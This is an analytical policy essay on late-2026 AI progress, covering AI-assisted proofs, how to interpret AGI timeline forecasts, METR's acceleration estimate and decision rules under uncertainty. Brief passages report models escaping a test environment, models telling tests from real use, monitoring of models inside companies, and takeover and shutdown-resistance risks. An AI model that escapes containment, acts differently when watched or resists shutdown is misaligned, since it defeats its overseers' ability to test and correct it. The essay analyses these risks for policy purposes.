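On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. Prime numbers become rarer as one counts upwards, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The hypothesis strictly limits how far that estimate can be from the true count.

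Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it the next day and confirmed that all the steps were valid.

It followed other results of the same kind. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. On 30 November Anthropic published four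 papers by an internal model on lattice cryptography, which is supposed to withstand quantum computers. One describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break the American standards but expects the attack to improve.

These results refute the idea that human ability is a fixed ceiling in mathematics. They also refute Lovelace's objection as a claim about performance, since nobody knew how to order a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In October, Landgrebe and Smith had predicted that models would fail on material absent from their training data, but no training data contained this proof. Their complaints about benchmarks, such as leaked answers and judges who prefer long and confident replies, don't apply to it either, because there was no answer to leak and a proof-checker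 tests only whether a proof is valid.

Their main thesis survives because it is about complex systems, whereas mathematics has explicit rules. So do the theorems about the difficulty of mathematics. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that finding proofs is intractable in general. Even in the elementary algebra of real numbers, where a mechanical procedure can settle every statement, the time required can grow exponentially with the statement's length. But worst-case difficulty does not mean that a particular theorem is too hard to prove. The Lean proof also shows that the Riemann hypothesis is not one of Gödel's unprovable truths.

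Mathematics also suits machines unusually well. A program can make a million failed attempts at a proof for only the cost of electricity, and a checker will identify the one that works. Negotiators and surgeons have no such checker and get far fewer attempts, so a machine's success in mathematics is weak evidence about whether it could do their work.

### What systems still do badly

Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. Supervisors would face the same difficulty with a machine that gave correct advice on something no program can check.

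MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search, starting with a simpler setting and then moving to one in which he thought he could combine two ideas, and that Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine described the limits of AI in another part of number theory. AI-assisted searches had found elliptic curves that broke a long-standing record, but they used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

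Reliability is harder to judge. Landgrebe and Smith say that errors in AI-written software raise maintenance costs and cause outages, though they add that the models are very effective when people review the output carefully. They also cite an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. The auditors examined 138 problems from a programming benchmark, all of which a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith take this as a reason to distrust high scores, but some of the faulty tests had rejected correct solutions, so the benchmark also understated the models' ability. Companies that stopped reviewing AI-written code and published the results would provide better evidence.

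In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith argue that no training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the bodily know-how that people use without thinking. This claim is too strong, because engineers can record the movements of both people and robots. But a machine's ability to prove a theorem about prime numbers is not evidence that it can do physical work such as lifting a patient out of bed.

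These results also do not show that AI improvement sustains itself. AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, but people still choose the goals, buy the chips and approve the training runs. No company has publicly shown a model that designed and trained its own successor without people.

### Which claim a policy needs

A government can identify the assumption behind each decision and check it, since it rarely has to decide whether machines will surpass people in every respect.

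| Decision | What it assumes | The evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund research on controlling superintelligence | Machines could surpass people at some time | No argument shows that they cannot |
| Replace encryption sooner than planned | AI can make discoveries in one field | It already has |
| Guard and monitor models inside the companies that build them | Models could outdo their supervisors at hacking, planning or deception | Strong for hacking, less clear for the rest |
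| Promise displaced office workers that retraining will find them new jobs | AI will not match people at most paid work | Doubtful for work at a computer, better for physical work |
| Stop training nurses | Machines will surpass people in every respect, including physical care | Very weak |

The first decision, whether to fund the research, depends only on whether machines will ever surpass human intelligence. Someone who opposes the research because they think superintelligence is impossible needs an argument like Landgrebe and Smith's to succeed completely, while a supporter needs only reasonable doubt about it. The opponent may still be right that the money would do more good elsewhere.

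Whether machines surpass human intelligence "in every respect" matters most for plans that would leave people without a replacement if the machines fell short. For example, a country that closed its nursing schools because a model had proved the Riemann hypothesis would be assuming that skill in mathematics carries over to nursing. If that assumption were wrong, training new nurses would take years.

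The sceptical arguments offer little reassurance about controlling AI. Thorstad doubts an intelligence explosion but is prepared to grant human-level AI. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is about resembling people, which a machine doesn't need to do to break into a computer network. Landgrebe and Smith deny that machines can master complex systems, but they agree that machines can model rule-governed ones, and computer networks consist largely of these. OpenAI has already given Astra its "critical" rating for cybersecurity, and some of the company's models have escaped from a test environment. Even a minister who is certain that no machine will ever match human wisdom has a reason to ask how the companies guard their models.

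## Reading forecasts of when it might happen

In the spring of 2026, the median expert on a large forecasting panel gave 2050 as the date for AGI. That November, a small research group wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. A minister who finds both dates in one briefing would do well to check what event each group meant, who answered and when, what they assumed, and how much they disagreed among themselves. Without those details, she might conclude that forecasters know nothing, or choose whichever date suits her budget.

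### Why one date is 2050 and another 2027

The later date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. The system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. This is a high standard, since a system that surpassed the best lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fail if it translated only as well as an average translator.

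The institute also asked for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. An expert who expects the system in 2040, but thinks her colleagues will take another five years to agree that it exists, should therefore answer 2045. Questions like this are easy to misreport. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented early results from the same panel, the institute had to revise its report after an error involving such a question.

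The earlier date is for a "superhuman AI researcher". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a company has one when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Such a system would not need to know any law or accountancy, so it could arrive well before the panel's AGI.

Definitions explain only part of the gap, because the forecasters also disagree about timing. Lifland and colleagues, who write for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The panel's experts gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century.

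Timing may explain some of the disagreement. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, before the release of Astra and the autumn's mathematical proofs. One of its other forecasts was nearly out of date before the survey closed. METR measures the longest software tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Lifland and colleagues wrote five days after METR published new evidence that progress had sped up.

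The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If governments imposed a long pause next spring and no superhuman researcher appeared in 2027, that would not show the forecast was wrong.

### Turning a conditional date into a probability

The panel's date has a condition too, and it changes the meaning of the headline. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The year 2050 is the date by which the experts gave even odds if that happens. To get the chance of AGI by 2050 without the condition, multiply the two: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%. The same calculation works for the other dates the institute published:

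| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives this century | Chance by then, without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

When a newspaper reports that "experts expect AGI by 2050", the experts' own figures therefore imply a 60% chance that it will not arrive by then. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 by linear interpolation between the table's rows. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047, so their unconditional chance by 2047 is 40%.

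This is an approximation, because the panelist with the median answer on whether AGI will arrive may not be the one with the median answer on when. The exact method is to multiply each panelist's two answers and then take the median of the results.

### How the wording moves the answer

The best evidence on how wording affects forecasts comes from a survey that is now dated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The dates below are the years by which the combined forecasts gave each outcome a 50% chance, with the results of two earlier rounds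 for comparison.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2023 survey's forecast date for occupations is 69 years later than its date for tasks. Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 about tasks and 774 about occupations, so some accounts are wrong to say that the same researchers contradicted themselves. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so a real difference of opinion between the groups is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

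They do not know what explains the difference between the two groups' answers. One possibility is that the occupations group first had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may have made full automation harder to imagine. Another possibility is that only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the occupations question to one new group without the preliminary questions and to another with the instruction.

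A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the participants estimated the years for given probabilities ("In how many years will there be a 50% chance?"), and the others estimated the probabilities for given years ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). For the tasks question, the forecast time until a 50% chance was 17 years with the first wording and 34 with the second.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the answers and found that the date for tasks (2047) had been reported far more widely than the equally valid date for occupations (2116). He combined the two questions and recommended publishing a range, from a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. The researchers disagreed more than this range shows. A quarter of them gave a chance below 1% of full automation by 2048, and another quarter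 gave one above 60%.

Other questions aren't about dates, though people quote the answers as if they were. In a 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Tech Policy Press covered the poll under the headline "Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent". But a researcher could doubt that larger versions of existing models will be enough and still expect someone to find the missing method within five years. It is also unclear what counted as a "current approach" in early 2025, or whether the models of late 2026 are scaled-up versions of it.

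Some forecasts are too vague to be proved wrong. Baum and Villasenor (2023) wrote in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* that AGI "may still be far off", but they gave no date or probability, so their statement would be consistent with AGI arriving in 2026 or in 2300.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

Most forecasts of an early date depend on AI speeding up AI research, and until recently the public evidence for this was mainly AI companies' own statements. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes METR's investigation at Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment but accepted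 free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It based this on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores have recently grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

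The next question is how much of the acceleration is due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors probably more important in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

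News reports omitted some of these qualifications. According to the summary of an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. The summary left out the limit to well-specified tasks and replaced the 19-month baseline with "a year ago". Well-specified tasks include programming exercises with a clear right answer. The estimate may not apply to less clearly defined work, such as deciding which product to build.

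Lifland and colleagues treat METR's estimate as their most important piece of evidence. They attribute 80% of a doubling to AI, which is an acceleration of 1.7 times on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). If the true total acceleration were 1.3 times, the same calculation would give only 1.2, and their case for 2027 would be much weaker. If it were 3 times, the result would be 2.4. Their various methods mostly gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error there would affect them all, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

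### Who has been wrong, and in which direction

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have had a good forecast.

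Todd includes his own mistakes. He had expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters did, and models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, which the companies passed by July. The largest error was about research mathematics. In December 2024, the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem such as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of them, followed in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

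However, most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now, even though they expected AI's capabilities to improve much more slowly than they did. An employment ministry should pay attention to this difference in accuracy between forecasts of capabilities and forecasts of economic effects.

Bold predictions by famous people have a worse record. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five that had come due by September, four of which failed. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct forecast was of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Todd's conclusion is about panels and surveys, not individual predictions like these. Five hand-picked examples prove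 little, but they show that a headline forecast can easily be too early.

The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. Members of the group moved their dates later over 2025, then earlier again in April 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later they made the sharp move to 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now infer from METR's work, and they have not settled on what the model got wrong.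 The revision was reasonable given the new evidence, but it also shows that their next one could be just as large.

Eighteen months is a short record, and the forecasts in it are not independent. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Forecasters who assumed it would fade then underestimated gains in mathematics, programming and revenue, so their three errors are closer to one. If the trend does fade in 2027, the same people may look prudent. No one has yet been able to score a forecast of AGI itself. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. Todd's results are a good reason to suspect that the panel's date of 2050 is too late, but they don't show by how many years.

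### Combining forecasts

Suppose three advisers estimate the chance that a system meeting the panel's definition will exist by 2040. One says 10%, one 40% and one 75%. The simple average is 125 ÷ 3, or about 42%.

Another method is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the three forecasts become 1/9, 2/3 and 3. Averaging their logarithms and converting back to odds gives the cube root of their product, 2/9, which is about 0.61. Dividing 0.61 by 1.61 turns these odds into a probability of about 38%.

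The two methods are close here, but they diverge if the most sceptical adviser becomes more certain:

| Sceptic's forecast | Simple average | Average in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 38% |
| 1% | 39% | 21% |
| 0% | 38% | 0% |

Whether an adviser answers 10% or 1% makes little difference to the simple average but a large difference to the log-odds average. That large difference is appropriate if she has good grounds for 1%, but not if she is just overconfident. A single answer of 0% can pull the log-odds average to 0% whatever the other advisers answer. Adamczewski could not use this method on the 2023 survey because, for nearly every year, many researchers' curves were practically at 0% or 100%.

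The mean is a worse summary of forecast dates than the median. When Grace and colleagues asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few people gave enormous numbers.

No method of averaging can fix the problem of forecasts that answer different questions. The midpoint of 2027 and 2050 falls in 2038, but neither group forecast that date or defined the event it would refer to. An average of 42% also hides whether the advisers agree. If all three had said 42%, the minister could move on to what to do about it. If they said 10%, 40% and 75%, she should first ask the advisers at the two ends what each knows that the other doesn't.

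### Common misreadings

The most common mistake is to read a median as a prediction that AGI will arrive in that year. An expert whose median is 2050 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive after 2050 as before it, and may not consider 2050 itself especially likely.

People also confuse the median with the most likely year. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, and 2029 and the next few years 10% each. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described a most likely course of events, and that its authors' medians were later. If 2027 passes without those events, critics will say the forecast failed, even though its authors thought a later date was more likely than not.

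The confidence interval around a survey's average shows how precisely the average has been estimated, so a narrow interval doesn't mean that experts agree. The interval in the 2023 survey was narrower than the previous year's because Grace and colleagues had questioned about four times as many people, but individual researchers' forecasts were still decades apart.

Finally, if different people answer a survey each time, its date can move when nobody has changed their mind, or stay the same when people have. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which new participants gave 2060 as the even-odds date for human-level machine intelligence, almost the same as the 2016 result. But participants from 2016 who answered again had moved from 2062 to 2076. A reader who saw only the new participants' date would have concluded that opinion was stable. *A visualization of changing AGI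 timelines*, a LessWrong post, therefore follows named individuals over time.

### What a policymaker should take from the spread

The range of forecast dates is more useful than any single date within it. The panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance that it will not have arrived by 2065. A department that plans as if AGI were impossible before 2040 is ignoring that 20% chance, even though the panel's members have recently tended to expect progress later than it came. Committing everything to AGI by 2030 means relying on the forecasters with the earliest dates, who have revised them repeatedly. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for.

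Officials should also note when they can check each forecast. They will have to wait decades to check the panel's median, but they can check the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2027. Before then, METR or another evaluator could repeat the Anthropic measurement with the same method. A result near 1.1 would undermine the case for the early dates, while a result near 3 would make 2050 very hard to defend.

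## Making policy when capabilities are uncertain

Governments have to set budgets and pass laws before anyone knows which forecasters were right. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries, and it deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

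Some findings in the International AI Safety Report 2026 soon went out of date. The report appeared in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May, METR found that one model could do so for tasks that take just over three hours. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators may miss a dangerous ability. They consider it plausible that progress will stall by 2030, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically.

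### Expected cost

Suppose a government has three options. It can wait and take no new measures. It can prepare by funding things like computer security, skilled inspectors and emergency plans. Or it can halt the training of more capable models. For simplicity, assume that either progress stalls or dangerous systems arrive. The losses below are illustrative, on a scale where 100 is the damage that dangerous systems would do to a country that had waited.

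| Option (illustrative costs) | If progress stalls | If dangerous systems arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare | 5 | 40 |
| Halt | 40 | 10 |

Halting costs 40 even if the danger never appears, because the country gives up useful products and has to pay for enforcement.

The expected cost of an option is the average of its two costs, weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of danger is p, the expected costs are:

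- 100p for waiting;
- 5(1 − p) + 40p = 5 + 35p for preparing;
- 40(1 − p) + 10p = 40 − 30p for halting.

If p is the chance of danger, waiting and preparing have the same expected loss when 100p = 5 + 35p, which puts p at about 8%. Preparing and halting have the same expected loss when 5 + 35p = 40 − 30p, which puts p at about 54%. Preparing has the lowest expected loss between those two figures, so a minister who puts the chance of danger at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 50% should both choose to prepare.

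Now suppose preparation works less well, so that dangerous systems would do damage of 80 to a prepared country instead of 40. Preparing is then the best option only if the chance of danger is between 20% and 33%. Two ministers who agree that the chance is 40% should choose differently if one expects damage of 40 and the other expects 80. The first should prepare, with an expected loss of 19 against 28 for halting. The second should halt, because preparing would have an expected loss of 35. If the damage to a prepared country rose above about 89, preparing would not be the best option at any probability.

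How well preparations work can matter as much as how likely AGI is, and governments can test their preparations now. For example, a health ministry can stage a mock attack on a hospital network and count how many wards keep working, even though it can't find out by experiment when AGI will arrive.

The method assumes that somebody can supply the probabilities and costs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can do this for AI catastrophes. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no such records or rules, so their estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. It may even be unclear whether a restriction meant to prevent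 a catastrophe would make one more or less likely.

They are right that an estimated 10% chance of catastrophe has much weaker support than an insurer's 10%. But a rough estimate is sometimes enough, as in the table, where preparing is the best option over a wide range of probabilities. A government also can't avoid the question by refusing to give a probability. If the costs in the table were right, a government that chose to wait would be acting as if the chance of danger were below 8%.

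### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Expected-cost reasoning can also give absurd results when one possible loss is enormous. Suppose the damage from dangerous systems is a billion instead of 100, perhaps because the analyst counts everyone who would never be born after human extinction. Preparing still prevents 60% of that damage and halting 90%, and the costs if progress stalls are unchanged. Halting is then the best option if the chance of danger exceeds about one in nine million. Nobody can tell whether the true chance is above or below that, so a guess would decide the policy.

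Eliezer Yudkowsky called an extreme case of this "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely his story is, he can always name a larger number of victims.

One response is to ignore any probability below a fixed limit, but small risks can add up. If a reactor has 10,000 parts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a meltdown, the total risk is about 1%, and an engineer who dismissed each part separately would miss it. Another response is that a halt might also carry a remote chance of catastrophe. Enforcing it worldwide could require an authority so powerful that it became a permanent tyranny, and an analyst who counts tiny chances of extinction should count this chance too.

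Many arguments for acting on AI do not depend on tiny probabilities. The forecasting panel's figures imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The chance of a catastrophe must be lower than that, but few people who worry about one put it as low as one in nine million. An analyst can check whether the result depends on an enormous loss by capping the loss and repeating the calculation. If preparing is still the better choice with the loss capped at 100, the recommendation does not depend on how anyone values unborn generations.

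### Minimax regret

A government that distrusts probability estimates could use minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. An option's regret is how much worse its outcome is than the outcome of the best option in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret.

| Option | Regret if progress stalls | Regret if dangerous systems arrive | Maximum regret |
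|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Prepare | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Halt | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The rule recommends preparing, which has a maximum regret of 30. But if preparation works less well and a prepared country suffers damage of 80, the maximum regret of preparing rises to 70, and the rule recommends halting, which has a maximum regret of 40. The recommendation changes when the damage to a prepared country passes 50.

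The rule still needs estimates of cost, and it does not use probabilities even when there is good evidence about them. It would lead to the same choice whether the chance of danger were one in a million or 99%.

The rule's result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose an official adds the option of seizing every AI chip in the country, which costs 95 if progress stalls and nothing if dangerous systems arrive. Its maximum regret is 95, so the rule rejects it. But adding it lowers the best possible cost in the dangerous case from 10 to 0, which raises the maximum regret of preparing from 30 to 40, the same as that of halting. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result.

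### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed another approach for deep uncertainty, robust decision making, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts look for a plan that does acceptably well under many different assumptions, even if it is not the best under any of them. They use a computer model to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They then find out what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with them and run the model again. The people involved do not have to agree on which future is most likely.

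A small version of this analysis can be done by hand. The table shows which option has the lowest expected cost for each combination of three probabilities of danger and three assumptions about how much damage a prepared country would suffer.

| Chance of danger | Damage of 40 | Damage of 60 | Damage of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Prepare | Wait | Wait |
| 30% | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |
| 50% | Prepare | Halt | Halt |

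Preparing has the lowest loss in five of the nine cases. At 10%, its loss is never more than 2.5 points above that of waiting, so choosing it there does little harm. It does worst against the best option in the bottom right corner, where its loss is 42.5 points and that of halting is 25, a gap of 17.5. Waiting and halting have larger gaps in their own worst cases, 27.5 and 28.5 points. A planner would therefore base the plan on preparation and try to reduce the loss in the bottom right corner, for example by arranging to halt if emergency drills go badly and the evidence of danger grows.

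Analysing AI policy this way is difficult because nobody has an accepted model of how much a larger testing budget reduces the chance of a catastrophe. A water company, by contrast, can use equations for rainfall, reservoirs and demand to predict shortages. The results also depend on which cases the analyst includes. If the analyst added a row for 70%, halting would be the best option in all three of that row's cases, and would then be best in as many cases overall as preparing.

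Such models can also miss how people react to the policy. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that risk-based rules assume officials can list the harms in advance and that companies will respond predictably. But a company may split up a product or redesign it to fit a less regulated category, which moves the harm elsewhere. Paz recommends treating each policy as a hypothesis, simulating how people might respond, and revising the policy as results come in. The paper does not measure how often harms move in this way.

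### The precautionary principle

The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a well-known version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rule is modest because the measures must still be worth their cost. Stronger versions require whoever wants to introduce a technology to show that it is safe before anyone may use it.

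The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids every course of action, because precautions have risks too. A regulator that keeps driverless cars off the road until someone proves them safe leaves the driving to people, who also cause fatal crashes. A ban on models that find software flaws would hinder criminals, but also a hospital's security staff, who could have used the models to find the flaws first. Choosing the option with the least bad worst case does not always help, because options can tie. In the first table, preparing and halting both have a worst possible cost of 40, which comes from dangerous AI if the choice is to prepare and from the halt itself if the choice is to halt.

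The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would limit the strong precautionary principle to decisions that meet certain conditions: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, and people care little about the gains they would give up. Restricting AI as a whole probably fails the last condition, since most people would care about losing new medical treatments. A ban on systems designed to resist shutdown comes much closer to meeting it.

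### Measures that help in every scenario

Some measures are worth having whether AI stalls, develops slowly or becomes dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies. Such policies include protecting a free press, hiring technical experts in government, requiring developers to disclose more about risky systems, and setting up early warning and incident reporting. Fixing the flaws in a hospital's network protects patients from ordinary criminals even if no advanced AI ever attacks it.

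Another reason for such measures, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that safeguards on AI models will sometimes fail. They favour several layers of protection. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same trick defeats them all, the second and third add nothing, so the layers should work in different ways. For example, a filter on a chatbot and a laboratory supplier's identity check are unlikely to share a weakness.

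The name "no regret" is slightly misleading, because these measures still take money and staff time. A city that hires a security engineer may have to do without a social worker. A more serious objection is that the measures everyone can support may be too weak for the worst case.

### Resilience or prohibition

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should centre their whole strategy on resilience, the capacity to withstand shocks and recover from them. Their opponents want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

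Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, like earlier general-purpose technologies. An organisation would not give a system control over important decisions until the system had performed reliably on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paper clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

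"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, a "speculative" risk because nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. It compares this risk to an asteroid that, in early 2025, seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The paper therefore recommends more research before drastic measures. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the astronomers had seven years and knew which measurements they needed. With AI, the first conclusive evidence of the risk might be the catastrophe itself.

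They also argue that trying to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations would fail. Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compares such restrictions with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which took treaties, inspectors and even military confrontation. That effort could at least rely on controlling enriched uranium, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Limiting AI to a few companies would also concentrate power, and the restrictions could stop working if someone found a much cheaper way to train a model.

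Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen the possible targets of attacks than restrict AI models. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skills, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA without restricting any model. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale that no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders used them to repair their own software. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They also admit that their approach depends on ordinary policymaking, which the US government has done poorly.

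In *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for prohibiting runaway development towards superintelligence and having strong institutions manage the powerful general systems that already exist. He believes that AGI would take power away from the people who built it. If he is right, resilience has a limit, because a society that has lost control to a superintelligence may never recover. The prohibition would have to be international, because developers could move abroad to escape a purely domestic ban, such as the one the Sanders–Casar bill would create.

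Aguirre thinks such a ban is enforceable because the most capable systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are scarce and very hard to make. Manufacturers could also build in controls that make a chip report its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop working unless a regulator regularly renews its licence. He considers chips easier to control than uranium in this respect.

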